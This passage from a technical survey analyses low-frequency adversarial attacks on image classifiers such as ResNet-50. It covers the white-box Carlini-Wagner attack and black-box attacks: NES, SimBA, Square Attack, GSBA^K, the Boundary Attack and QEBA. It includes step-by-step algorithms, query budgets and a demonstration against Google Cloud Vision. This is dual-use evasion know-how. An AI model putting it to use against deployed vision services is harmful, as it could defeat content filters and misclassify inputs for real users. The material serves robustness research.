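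They also tried a nonrandom subspace, made up of combinations of shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with about 228 times fewer dimensions than the image. A perturbation from this subspace, too faint to see, made the network label the picture a pineapple. An arbitrary subspace of modest size can therefore be enough for an attack, and a low-frequency one is especially effective only if it does better than the random baseline. At r = 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, that baseline multiplies the margin by 8, 16 and 32.

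### A white-box test on ResNet-50

Guo and colleagues measured how the restriction affects the size of the perturbation needed by an attacker with full access to the network. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradient descent to minimise the sum of two terms. The first is the size of the perturbation, multiplied by a constant. The second is the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the highest rival logit, and it becomes zero once the rival leads by a chosen amount. In the restricted runs, they optimised only the low-frequency DCT coefficients.

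The first four columns of the table are results from the paper. The remaining columns are calculations that do not appear there. The length is converted from the MSE, and the implied captured share is the full-space MSE divided by the restricted MSE. This ratio equals (D / D_S)² if the boundary is flat and the attack finds the shortest perturbation.

| Ratio r | Dimensions | Success | Average MSE | Length | MSE relative to r = 1 | Random-subspace prediction | Implied captured share |
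|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 100% | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.05 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.23 | 2.5 | 64 | 40% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.92 | 5.8 | 256 | 17% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.85 | 5.6 | 1,024 | 18% |

At r = 1/8, the attack still succeeded on every image, and the MSE rose by a factor of 2.5. In a random subspace of the same size, it should have risen by a factor of 64. By the projection formula, the low-frequency subspace contains about 40 per cent of the boundary normal's squared length in 1.6 per cent of the dimensions, roughly 26 times the share a random subspace would contain.

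The other 60 per cent of the shortest perturbation's energy lies outside the subspace, at higher frequencies. The estimate is therefore compatible with the high-frequency look of unrestricted perturbations, even though each low-frequency dimension carries far more than its equal share of the energy.

The extra length matters little to an attacker under the usual success criterion. Guo and colleagues limit black-box attacks to a length of 12.27, nearly four times the average length at r = 1/8. With a captured share of 40 per cent, a limit of 12.27 inside the subspace is equivalent to about 7.8 in the full space. In a random subspace of equal size, it would be equivalent to about 1.5, which is less than the average margin.

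The last row of the table can't be read in the same way. The average MSE is slightly lower at r = 1/32 than at r = 1/16, even though the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one and so can't have a smaller margin on any given image. This is probably because the averages cover only successful attacks, which at r = 1/32 are the easier 56 per cent of images. The flat model also doesn't easily explain the failures, because under it some perturbation in S succeeds unless the captured share is exactly zero. The other 44 per cent of images may have normals almost perpendicular to the subspace, or boundaries that bend away from the image. They may also need changes that would push pixels below 0 or above 1, or the search may have stopped too early.

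### What could be wrong with the 40 per cent

Selection bias can't explain the result at r = 1/8, because the attack succeeded on every image both there and in the full space. Other assumptions could still change the estimate.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, but the boundary only has to be flat over a short distance. With a captured share of 40 per cent, the shortest perturbation in S moves D towards the boundary and about 1.2 D sideways, compared with 7.9 D sideways in a random subspace of equal size. If the boundary is a sphere of radius 10 D that curves around the image, the measured factor of 2.5 corresponds to a captured share of 34 per cent. If it curves away from the image, the share is 46 per cent. Curvature could produce the whole effect, with a captured share no better than random, only if the radius were as small as about 1.9 D. Fawzi and colleagues found no curvature that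 strong on VGG networks, but they looked along random directions. The boundary could be much more curved along the low frequencies, and their cross-sections would probably not show it.

The attack finds only upper bounds on both margins, so its errors also affect the estimate. If it overshot by the same proportion in both spaces, the errors would cancel. If it overshot by a larger proportion in the full space, where it has 150,528 variables to optimise instead of 2,352, the estimate of 40 per cent is too high. For example, if the unrestricted perturbation were 20 per cent longer than necessary, the true share would be 28 per cent, still 18 times the random baseline. If it overshot by a larger proportion in the restricted space, the true share would be above 40 per cent.

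Having many classes also inflates the estimate. With 1,000 labels, the nearest boundary inside S may belong to a different class from the nearest boundary overall, and the attacker can cross whichever is closest inside S. This makes little difference for a random subspace, which captures nearly the same share of every boundary's normal. In a low-frequency subspace the share may vary widely from class to class, and the 40 per cent is then an effective figure for the attack, higher than the true share for the nearest boundary overall.

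Averaging over images has the opposite effect. Dividing the average full-space MSE by the average subspace MSE gives a harmonic mean of the captured shares, weighted by squared margin, so images with low shares and images far from the boundary count most. If half the images had a share of 25 per cent and the other half 100 per cent, all with equal margins, the average MSE would rise by a factor of 2.5, the same as if every image had a share of 40 per cent, although the plain average share would be 62.5 per cent.

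Maiya and colleagues offer a partial check. They computed the gradient of the network's highest logit with respect to the perturbation, took its DCT and averaged the result over validation images. For normally trained models, the gradients were strongest in the low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from it, but in the high frequencies on CIFAR-10. This held across architectures and image sizes, so the 40 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to a network trained on CIFAR-10. Their maps don't confirm the figure for ImageNet either. They number the frequencies from 0 to 63 and count everything up to 32 as low, a far wider range than r = 1/8. They also display the maps with equalised contrast, which shows where the gradient is stronger but not by how much.

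### Random noise inside the subspace

The white-box test shows what an attacker can achieve by finding the best direction in S. An attacker who draws a random direction instead depends on a different quantity. Let u be a random unit vector in S and ρ the length of the noise. The noise moves the image towards the boundary by ρ⟨u, n⟩ = ρ⟨u, P_S n⟩. For large m, the component of u along any fixed direction in S is very nearly normally distributed with variance 1/m. The movement therefore has a standard deviation of ρ‖P_S n‖/√m, and the probability that it exceeds D is

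Φ(−D√m / (ρ‖P_S n‖)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the full space this becomes Φ(−D√d/ρ).

The success of random noise thus depends on ‖P_S n‖²/m, the share of the normal captured per dimension. Enlarging a subspace never hurts an attacker who can optimise, but it hurts one who uses random noise if the new dimensions hold less of the normal on average than the existing ones. Using the implied shares, noise at r = 1/8 should work like full-space noise 5.1 times as long, and noise at r = 1/16 like full-space noise 6.6 times as long. The flat model predicts a further gain from 1/8 to 1/16 whenever the captured share falls by less than a factor of four, and the share implied by the white-box figures falls only from 40 to 17 per cent.

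Guo and colleagues ran this experiment on ResNet-50 with 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images. They drew noise uniformly from a sphere of radius ρ in the low-frequency subspace, for ρ between 0 and 20, and recorded how often the label changed. Success increased with ρ at every ratio r, and noise in the full space did worst. The area under the curve of success rate against noise size was largest around r = 1/8. These results confirm the main prediction, that random noise works much better at low frequencies, but not the predicted gain at r = 1/16.

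For an image with the average length from the white-box test, D = 2.05, and the longest noise, ρ = 20, the argument of Φ is −7.8 at r = 1/8 and −6.0 at r = 1/16, so both probabilities are practically zero. With D = 0.5, they are 2.8 and 7.2 per cent. If boundaries are flat, the noise experiment registers only images that were already close to the boundary, while the white-box averages give most weight to images far from it. The two groups may have different captured shares, which could explain the mismatch.

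Curvature could matter much more here than in the white-box test. Noise of length 20 moves the image almost entirely sideways, so even a slight bend in the boundary has a large effect. If the boundary were a sphere of radius 100 curving around an image with D = 2.05, typical noise of length 20 would cross it, whatever the captured share. The optimised perturbation at r = 1/8 moves the image 2.5 sideways, and at that distance the same sphere would be only about 0.03 closer. The best ratio for random noise may therefore depend on the boundary's average curvature across the directions in S, which neither the white-box test nor Fawzi and colleagues' cross-sections show.

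Images may also differ in which frequencies their boundary normals concentrate in. Guo and colleagues vary r in their decision-based attack because they expected this. If so, a small subspace might do very well on some images and fail on others, while r = 1/8 does reasonably well on most, which would explain why it has the largest average area.

Finally, the predicted gain at 1/16 is sensitive to which images the average MSE includes. If the MSE there includes only successful attacks, it omits the 4.5 per cent of images on which the attack failed. Suppose those images could be fooled only with perturbations of length about 20, compared with 4.9 for the rest. Including them would lower the implied share at 1/16 to 10 per cent, a quarter of the share at 1/8, and the predicted advantage would disappear.

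### Fewer dimensions or a larger captured share

A query-limited attacker falls between these two cases, with some information about the best direction in S but not all of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*, analysed such attackers when they see only labels. One factor in their lower bound on the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is the length of the projected gradient divided by that of the full gradient. For a linear classifier and a linear projection, the cosine for the expected estimate equals this ratio, which is the square root of the captured share. If S captures 40 per cent, the cosine is at most 0.63. A finite number of queries adds random error, which grows with the number of dimensions. They prove that there is an optimal subspace size, which balances the captured share against this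 error.

The implied shares give a rough estimate of which subspace is better for an attacker who can read scores. With q independent probes in an m-dimensional subspace, where q is at most m, the attacker recovers on average q/m of the projected gradient's squared length. After 500 probes, the attacker has recovered 8.5 per cent of the full gradient's squared length at r = 1/8 and 14.7 per cent at r = 1/16, compared with 0.3 per cent in the full space. Recovery at r = 1/16 can't exceed 17 per cent. The larger subspace, r = 1/8, reaches that level at about 1,000 probes and recovers more with further queries. These figures assume that the attacker estimates a single gradient, and they are as uncertain as the shares, but they show why the best ratio depends on the query budget.

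*SurFree* (2020), a decision-based attack, describes the same tradeoff in terms of distortion, which should fall faster in a smaller subspace but level off at a higher value. Zhang and colleagues enlarge the subspace until the average distance to the original image after 1,000 queries, measured on a validation set, stops shrinking. They found that the best size was fairly stable across models and datasets. Other attacks fix the size in advance. *GSBA^K* (2025), which uses the model's scores, sets r = 1/4 in all its experiments, following earlier decision-based attacks. On a 224 × 224 image that leaves 9,408 dimensions, four times as many as at the ratio that worked best for random noise.

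## Attacks that read the model's scores

An attacker who can read a model's probabilities or loss can learn from every query, because these scores change even when the predicted label doesn't. Some score-based attacks estimate the gradient by averaging many small probes, then step along it. Others try one change at a time and keep it if the score shifts in the attacker's favor. Both methods require choosing which directions to try, and restricting the search to a low-frequency subspace narrows that choice.

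### Natural evolution strategies

Natural evolution strategies (NES) replace the loss with a smoothed version of it. Let ℓ be a loss that falls as the attack comes closer to success. The attacker looks for an image z, within the allowed distance of the original, that minimises

E[ℓ(z + η)], with η drawn from a Gaussian N(0, σ²).

The gradient of this average can be computed from values of ℓ alone. Write u = z + η, so that the average becomes an integral of ℓ(u) against a Gaussian density centred on z. Moving z moves only the density, whose derivative with respect to z is the density itself times (u − z)/σ², or η/σ². Hence

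∇E[ℓ(z + η)] = (1/σ²) E[ℓ(z + η) η] ≈ (1/mσ²) Σ_i ℓ(z + η_i) η_i,

where the sum runs over m random offsets and each costs one query.

For small offsets, ℓ(z + η) ≈ ℓ(z) + ⟨g, η⟩, where g is the ordinary gradient. Multiplying this by η gives two terms. The term ⟨g, η⟩η averages to σ²g, the gradient the attacker wants, scaled by σ². The term ℓ(z)η averages to zero but adds a lot of noise in a small sample. Ilyas and colleagues reduce this noise by drawing offsets in pairs, η and −η, so that ℓ(z) cancels, and then take a projected gradient step with momentum.

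Even with pairs, a single gradient estimate is poor, and the attack works because many steps based on such estimates add up. Suppose the attack uses m pairs in a k-dimensional subspace that holds a share s of the gradient's squared length. If the loss is close to linear over the offsets, the squared cosine between the estimate and the gradient is about s × m/(m + k). In the full space of a 224 × 224 image, 50 pairs give a cosine of about 0.02.

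### The low-frequency version

Guo and colleagues change only the estimator's sampling distribution, drawing each η_i as Gaussian noise from the low-frequency DCT subspace. On average, the estimator then returns the projected gradient P_S g.

They tested both versions on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen target class whose loss the attacker could read. They allowed 100,000 queries and a change of at most 0.03 per value, with σ = 0.001 and r = 1/2. Low-frequency NES needed a median of 12,444 queries and a mean of 17,558, against 22,389 and 31,879 for ordinary NES. Low-frequency NES succeeded on 98.6 per cent of images and ordinary NES on 94.7 per cent, with nearly equal average ℓ2 lengths of 6.92 and 6.85. The medians cover only successful runs, so they probably understate the benefit a little, since ordinary NES failed more often.

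The speed-up is about 1.8. At r = 1/2 the subspace has a quarter of the dimensions, so the squared cosine of each estimate can improve by at most a factor of four, and by less if part of the gradient lies at higher frequencies. By this reasoning, a smaller subspace should do much better. At r = 1/8, with the 40 per cent share implied by the white-box test, the factor would be about 26. But Guo and colleagues found that the attack was not very sensitive to r, so they used one value for every image.

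Two features of the test may explain this. The white-box attack was untargeted, and the gradient towards a random target class may have a smaller share of its norm in the lowest frequencies than the normal to the nearest boundary does. The ℓ∞ limit also matters, because clipping reintroduces some high frequencies for any r.

AutoZOOM searches the latent space of a trained autoencoder instead of using a fixed set of cosine waves. It reportedly averages 13,525 queries for a targeted attack, fewer than low-frequency NES, but its perturbations have an average length of 26.74, nearly four times NES's. These results come from AutoZOOM's own paper, which used a different network, Inception-v3.

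### SimBA, one direction at a time

The Simple Black-box Attack, or SimBA, estimates no gradient. Guo and colleagues describe it in a few lines:

1. Choose a set Q of orthonormal directions and a step size ε. Start with δ = 0 and query the original image x for the probability of its true class.
2. Draw a direction q from Q at random, without replacement.
3. Query x + δ + εq. If the true class's probability has fallen, add εq to δ. Otherwise query x + δ − εq, and subtract εq from δ if that lowers the probability.
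4. If neither step helps, discard q. Return to step 2 until another class has the highest probability.

A targeted attack raises the target class's probability instead. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, since the first sign tried is right about half the time.

Orthogonality keeps the perturbation short, because its squared length is then the sum of the squared lengths of the steps. This is at most Tε² after T steps, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε√T. If the directions could overlap, the steps might all point nearly the same way and the length could approach εT. With ε = 0.2 and a thousand steps, that would be 200 instead of 6.3. However, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) point out in *Square Attack* that SimBA cannot undo a poor step, because every later direction is orthogonal to it.

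Each step of the pixel variant changes one colour value of one pixel by 0.2. The DCT variant changes the image along a single cosine wave at each step. It starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies (2,352 waves, if the eighth applies to each axis) and adds another 1/32 whenever it has used them all.

Before running the full attack, Guo and colleagues tested how often a step along a random direction lowers the true class's probability. In the low-frequency DCT basis, adding or subtracting the direction lowered it 98 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent in the pixel basis. If the probability changed linearly, one of the two would always work. When neither works, the curvature along that direction outweighs the slope, so the result suggests that the probability often has very little slope along single pixels.

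The full results, on a ResNet-50 in each case, are mixed:

| Test | Basis | Mean queries | Median queries | Average ℓ2 length | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | pixel | 1,665 | 944 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | DCT | 1,283 | 582 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| ImageNet, targeted | pixel | 7,899 | 7,038 | 9.53 | 100% |
| ImageNet, targeted | DCT | 8,824 | 4,854 | 7.04 | 96.5% |
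| CIFAR-10, targeted | pixel | 322 | 297 | 2.04 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | DCT | 353 | 312 | 2.21 | 100% |

(The paper's text gives slightly different figures for two entries, a mean of 1,232 queries for the untargeted DCT attack and failure on about 2.5 per cent of images for the targeted one.) Both variants used far fewer queries than NES, which averaged 28,174 in the same untargeted test and succeeded on 85.4 per cent of images.

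SimBA also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. Guo and colleagues tried to remove the top three labels it gave to each of 50 images, and succeeded on about 70 per cent after 5,000 calls per image. At the paper's quoted price of $1.50 per thousand calls, that is $7.50 per image.

### Where the cosine version loses

On ImageNet, the DCT variant has a lower median query count in both tests and shorter perturbations, but it fails more often. In the targeted test, its mean query count is higher because a few images take very many queries. Guo and colleagues see this as a basic tradeoff, in which low frequencies speed up the attack on most images but may not contain a suitable perturbation for the rest.

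Random search confined to a fixed low-frequency subspace can stall at a point where the projected gradient is zero but the full gradient isn't. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove in *Square Attack* that random search on a smooth loss brings the gradient arbitrarily close to zero, provided that the random updates overlap to some minimum degree with every possible direction. Updates from a fixed subspace violate this condition because they have no overlap with a gradient perpendicular to the subspace. (Square Attack's own ℓ∞ updates don't directly meet it either.) Adding higher frequencies lets the search move again, but SimBA's DCT variant does so only after it has used up the lower ones.

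On CIFAR-10 the DCT variant is slightly worse on every measure except success. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the smaller images. Keeping an eighth of the frequencies per axis leaves only 48 waves in a 32 × 32 colour image. Forty-eight steps of 0.2 produce a perturbation of length at most 1.39, but the average length was 2.21, so the typical attack must have used up these waves and moved on to higher frequencies. Maiya and colleagues found that gradients on CIFAR-10 are strongest at high frequencies, which also suggests that low-frequency attacks have less of an advantage there.

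Even on ImageNet, the gain is smaller than the white-box figures suggest. If the boundary is flat and the normal's squared length is spread evenly over the available directions, each step gains √(s/k) per unit of length in a k-dimensional subspace that captures a share s of that squared length, compared with √(1/d) in the pixel basis. For r = 1/8 and a share of 40 per cent, the ratio is about 5, but the median query counts differ by a factor of only 1.6. An uneven spread would explain some of the gap, since SimBA picks waves at random and would spend most of its steps on waves that barely affect the model's score. The share may also be well below 40 per cent.

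### Tiled gradients

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry reach a similar restriction without mentioning frequency. They test how similar the gradient is at neighbouring pixels by averaging it over square tiles, copying each average back across its tile, and measuring the cosine between the result and the original gradient. Averaging and copying back project the gradient onto the subspace of patterns that are constant within each tile, so the cosine is the square root of the share of the gradient's squared norm that this subspace captures.

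They combine this spatial prior with a temporal one. Successive gradients in an NES attack have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so their "bandit" attack starts each gradient estimate from the previous one. The table below gives its results on Inception-v3 with a cap of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Failures, ℓ∞ | Failures, ℓ2 | Mean queries, ℓ∞ | Mean queries, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 34.4% | 1,735 | 2,938 |
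| Bandit, previous gradient only | 11.6% | 30.4% | 1,214 | 2,421 |
| Bandit, previous gradient and tiles | 4.6% | 15.5% | 703 | 999 |

The query counts cover only the images on which NES succeeded, to keep the comparison fair. Averaged over each attack's own successes, the bandit without tiles uses slightly more queries than NES under the ℓ∞ limit (1,781 against 1,735), because it also succeeds on harder images. Comparing the last two rows shows that tiling removes about 42 per cent of the queries under the ℓ∞ limit and 59 per cent under the ℓ2 limit, and at least halves the failures.

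Tiling is in effect a low-frequency prior, because projecting onto the tiles acts as a low-pass filter with a gradual cut-off. With tiles of 8 × 8 pixels, the projection keeps on average 95 per cent of the squared length of a wave with a 64-pixel period along one axis, 41 per cent for a 16-pixel period, and nothing of a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. The tiled subspace differs from the DCT subspace mainly in the sharp edges of the tiles.

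### Square Attack

Square Attack is harder to classify. It is a random search, and its ℓ∞ version keeps the change to almost every pixel at +ε or −ε. Each iteration uses one query. The attack picks a square at a random position, sets the change in each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, and keeps the new values if they shrink the gap between the true class's score and the highest score of any other class. The squares start large, and a fixed schedule halves their area eight times over 10,000 iterations, which divides their side length by 16.

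The ℓ2 version can't set every pixel independently, because all pixels share one limit on the perturbation's ℓ2 norm. It picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one, and uses the freed norm for a new pattern in the other.

Andriushchenko and colleagues stress that their attack also searches over the positions of its squares, which earlier attacks fixed on a grid. They justify the use of squares by the structure of convolutional filters, not by frequency. They report that, for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, theirs improves average query efficiency by a factor of 1.8 to 3 over an earlier attack that searches over gradient signs on a progressively finer grid.

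Larger flat squares are more concentrated in low frequencies. Ignoring the image's borders, the DCT subspace at r = 1/8 contains about 95 per cent of the squared length of a square 64 pixels wide, 82 per cent at 16 pixels, 60 per cent at 8 pixels and 13 per cent at 3 pixels. The schedule therefore moves from low frequencies to high as the squares shrink, much as SimBA's DCT variant adds higher-frequency waves when it runs out of low ones.

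Square Attack's starting pattern does not fit this account. The attack begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in random colours, because Andriushchenko and colleagues found convolutional networks especially sensitive to them. They treat the stripes as high-frequency, but the stripes are constant from top to bottom and random only from left to right. On average, seven-eighths of their squared length lies outside the subspace at r = 1/8, and the eighth inside is eight times the share for independent pixel noise.

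Square Attack's success therefore doesn't show that low frequencies alone make an attack effective. Neighbouring pixels change together in its updates, as they do in low-frequency noise. But the attack also benefits from changing small regions, which a cosine wave spread over the whole picture can't do, and from keeping the perturbation near its size limit at every step. Replacing the squares with smooth bumps of the same size, while keeping the positions and schedule, would show how much the sharp edges matter.

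### GSBA^K and recent comparisons

*GSBA^K* (2025) uses the model's scores while searching along the decision boundary. It starts at the original image and takes large steps until the label changes, estimating the gradient for each step from 30 noisy queries. A binary search then finds the boundary. Next, it repeatedly estimates the gradient at the current boundary point and follows a semicircular path to another boundary point closer to the original. The number of queries per estimate grows with the square root of the iteration number. The "K" refers to the harder goal of replacing the model's top K labels instead of just one.

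All the noise comes from the low-frequency DCT subspace. The paper tests its choice of r = 1/4 on 100 ImageNet images, with a targeted attack on the top two labels of a ResNet-50. An attack counts as successful if its perturbation is no longer than 20.

| Ratio r | Dimensions | Median length, 4,000 queries | Median length, 8,000 queries | Success, 4,000 queries | Success, 8,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
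| 1 | 150,528 | 15.82 | 10.30 | 47% | 89% |
| 1/2 | 37,632 | 12.55 | 8.47 | 59% | 94% |
| 1/3 | about 16,700 | 11.74 | 7.05 | 64% | 95% |
| 1/4 | 9,408 | 9.29 | 5.72 | 72% | 99% |
| 1/6 | about 4,200 | 11.72 | 6.40 | 66% | 97% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 10.22 | 6.92 | 68% | 96% |

Every restricted subspace does better than the full space, and r = 1/4 has the best value in each column. The ranking among the smallest subspaces is uncertain. With 100 images, a success rate near 70 per cent has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and at 4,000 queries the median length rises from r = 1/4 to r = 1/6 and then falls at r = 1/8. Performance changes little near the best r, which fits the finding that low-frequency NES is not very sensitive to r.

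The noise in these experiments is faint. A standard deviation of 0.0002 per DCT coefficient changes each colour value by about 0.00005, roughly an eightieth of one step on the 255-step brightness scale. An ordinary image file can't store such a small change, so an attacker who has to upload files would need stronger noise.

*GSBA^K* also compares its attack with Square Attack, which it treats as the best earlier score-based method, on 1,000 images and an undefended ResNet-50. These are the success rates for changing the single top label:

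| Goal | ℓ2 limit | Queries | Square Attack | GSBA^K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 4 | 1,000 | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| Untargeted | 1 | 1,000 | 26.5% | 29.2% |
| Untargeted | 1 | 10,000 | 58.1% | 76.8% |
| Targeted | 4 | 10,000 | 35.5% | 71.6% |
| Targeted | 4 | 40,000 | 79.6% | 98.6% |

The two attacks perform about equally with few queries and an untargeted goal, but GSBA^K does better when the limit is tight, the budget is large or the goal is targeted. The attacks differ in much more than frequency, so this comparison is weak evidence about the subspace. The test of different ratios is better evidence because it varies only r.

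More recent papers treat score-based attacks as a stronger threat than decision-based ones but don't settle which score-based attack is best. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence but still describes Square Attack as very powerful, and states that strong score-based attacks need dozens of queries while decision-based ones need thousands. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes SimBA and Square Attack with a single random-search rule. In *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024) run NES, SimBA and Square Attack against the same networks, from small to large, but with unequal budgets. On colour images, NES gets 200 iterations of 30 samples each, while the other two attacks get 2,000 and 3,000 iterations, so the results can be used to compare the networks but not to rank the attacks. The public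 toolkit BlackboxBench makes more uniform tests possible. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) takes six score-based attacks from it but adapts them to search a generative model's latent space instead of the pixels.

The GSBA^K results also bear on the 40 per cent estimate of the captured share. Apart from clipping, its perturbations lie in the subspace at r = 1/4. After 30,000 untargeted queries, perturbations no longer than 1 succeeded on 87.9 per cent of images, those no longer than 2 on 99.3 per cent, and those no longer than 4 on all of them. The root-mean-square length is therefore at most 1.2. The white-box attack of Guo, Frank and Weinberger, which used gradients and searched the full space, averaged 2.05 on the same architecture. The weights and images may differ, and the white-box attack may have required the rival class's score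 to lead by some extra amount, but its lengths are probably well above the true margins.

If it overshot by the same proportion in the full space and at r = 1/8, the share is still 40 per cent. If only the full-space length was too long, the share at r = 1/8 is at most about 14 per cent, nine times what a random subspace of that size would capture. A share of 14 per cent would cut the predicted advantage of SimBA's DCT variant from a factor of 5 to a factor of 3, which is closer to the measured 1.6.

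## Attacks that see only the predicted label

An attacker who sees only the predicted label learns from each query only whether the model still mislabels the picture. Far from the decision boundary, small changes never alter the label, so label-only attacks start with a perturbation that already causes a wrong label and shorten it by searching along the boundary. The attacker can draw random steps for this search from a low-frequency subspace, or estimate the boundary normal within that subspace, which has fewer dimensions.

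### The boundary attack with low-frequency steps

Guo and colleagues run the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues as a loop:

1. Start from random noise and move it close to the boundary with a ten-step binary search along the line to the original picture.
2. Draw Gaussian noise, scale it and add it to the current picture.
3. Scale the perturbation back to its previous length, so that the picture gets no farther from the original.
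4. Move the picture a small fraction ε of the way towards the original.
5. Keep the new picture if its label is still wrong, discard it otherwise, and return to step 2.

The attacker can stop at any time because the model always mislabels the current picture. The low-frequency version draws the noise in step 2 from the low-frequency DCT subspace. A larger share of draws should then keep the wrong label, so the attack should waste fewer queries.

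The original attack adjusts both δ, the size of the noise step, and ε according to how often recent steps succeeded. In the low-frequency version, Guo and colleagues fix δ at 0.2 and adjust only ε, which starts at 0.01.

Hyperband, an algorithm that tries several settings in parallel and drops the weak ones, selects the frequency ratio r for each image. It starts several runs of the attack at each of r = 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. After every 500 iterations it stops the less successful half, until one run remains.

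The test used an undefended ResNet-50, 1,000 ImageNet images, an untargeted goal and a limit of 30,000 queries.

| Measure | Full space | Low frequency | Ratio in queries | Ratio in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median queries to reach an MSE of 0.001 | 4,020 | 1,128 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Queries to reach an average ℓ2 length of 6.98 | 14,217 | 2,926 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

The last column, calculated from the other figures, corrects for the different number of queries each attack makes per step. The full-space attack makes two, one after adding the noise and one after moving towards the original. The low-frequency version makes only one, because its δ is fixed and needs no feedback. A factor of two in the query saving therefore comes from this change to the algorithm, and the remaining factor of 1.8 in the median is about the same as the speed-up of low-frequency NES. A fairer test would also run the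 full-space attack with a fixed δ and one query per step, although a step as large as 0.2 may work badly in the full space.

Hyperband also makes the query count ambiguous. One run at each of the four ratios takes 2,000 queries in the first 500 iterations, more than the median of 1,128. If that median covers all the parallel runs, the attack must have fooled half the images before Hyperband dropped any run. If it covers only the surviving run, the attacker needs several times that many queries.

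Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision. They counted the attack as successful if a concept that was not on the service's original list ranked first and the perturbation's MSE was at most 0.001. On a picture that the service labelled "dog breed", the low-frequency attack put "close-up" first, and after 1,000 queries the change was fairly hard to see. The full-space attack hadn't found a small enough perturbation after 8,000 queries. Neither attack used the confidence scores that the service returns. The demonstration shows that the method can work on a commercial system, but it doesn't give a success rate.

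### Estimating the boundary normal from labels

The boundary attack discards every failed step, although failures also give information about where the boundary lies. HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) uses both successes and failures to estimate the boundary normal. Li and colleagues, who considered HSJA the strongest label-only attack when they wrote, built QEBA on it by restricting its random probes to a subspace.

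Each round of QEBA starts from a picture on the boundary. The attacker adds each of 100 small random probes to it separately and queries the label each time. The attacker then estimates the normal to the boundary by adding up the probes that give the wrong label and subtracting the others. In round t, the attacker moves along this estimate by the current distance from the original picture divided by √t, then returns to the boundary with a binary search towards the original picture.

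A few lines of algebra show how good such an estimate is. Suppose the boundary is flat and each probe u is Gaussian noise from a subspace S with m dimensions. Let φ be +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct, so that φ is the sign of ⟨u, n⟩. Write p for the unit vector along P_S n. Since u lies in S,

⟨u, n⟩ = ‖P_S n‖ ⟨u, p⟩,

and φ is also the sign of ⟨u, p⟩. The component of φu along p is therefore |⟨u, p⟩|, which is never negative and averages √(2/π). In the other m − 1 directions of S, the sign φ has nothing to do with the probe, and the components average zero.

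Now add up B such terms to get the estimate G. Its component along p is about B√(2/π), and the squared length of everything else is about Bm. With c = 2/π, this gives

cos²(G, p) ≈ cB² / (cB² + Bm) = cB / (cB + m).

G lies in S, so ⟨G, n⟩ = ‖P_S n‖ ⟨G, p⟩, and the cosine between the estimate and the true normal is about

‖P_S n‖ √(cB / (cB + m)).

An attacker who could measure ⟨u, n⟩ exactly would have B in place of cB, so a label on the boundary is about 64 per cent as useful as an exact measurement. Not seeing scores hurts the attacker mainly because it takes extra queries to reach the boundary and return to it after each move.

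The formula gives these cosines for a 224 × 224 colour image:

| Subspace | Assumed captured share | 100 probes | 1,000 probes | 10,000 probes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full space | 100% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1 |
| r = 1/4 | 25% | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| r = 1/8 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| r = 1/8 | 14% | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| r = 1/16 | 17% | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

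The 40 and 17 per cent shares come from the white-box test on ResNet-50. The 14 per cent figure is the lower estimate from that test, which allows for overshoot. The 25 per cent figure comes from QEBA's measurements.

A subspace helps most when queries are few. With 100 probes and a 40 per cent share, the estimate at r = 1/8 is about five times as good as in the full space. More probes bring the cosine closer to ‖P_S n‖ but never past it. The full space has no such limit, so it eventually gives a better estimate. Against r = 1/8, this takes about 150,000 probes with a 40 per cent share, or about 34,000 with a 14 per cent share.

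An estimate with a cosine of only 0.1 to the boundary's normal is still useful because an attacker can combine it with later estimates. An attacker who moved from the original picture along that estimate alone would reach a flat boundary only at ten times the margin. But if the current perturbation has a cosine a with the normal, and a new estimate at right angles to it has a cosine b, the best combination of the two has a cosine of √(a² + b²). On a flat boundary, 100 rounds of 100 probes can therefore do about as well as one estimate from 10,000 probes, before counting the queries for the binary searches.

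### What QEBA's theory and tests add

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for mutually orthogonal probes. As the probes get smaller, the expected cosine approaches c_m ρ √(B/m), where ρ = ‖P_S n‖ and c_m lies between 2/π and 1. In high dimensions c_m is close to √(2/π), so the two formulas agree when B is much smaller than m.

The theorem also covers curved boundaries, where a probe that is too long may land on the wrong side. Its lower bound on the cosine weakens as the probes get longer, and the tolerable probe length shrinks roughly as 1/√m. At r = 1/4, the probes can be about four times as long as in the full space before curvature weakens the bound by the same amount. Longer probes help against online services, where rounding the uploaded image can erase a faint probe.

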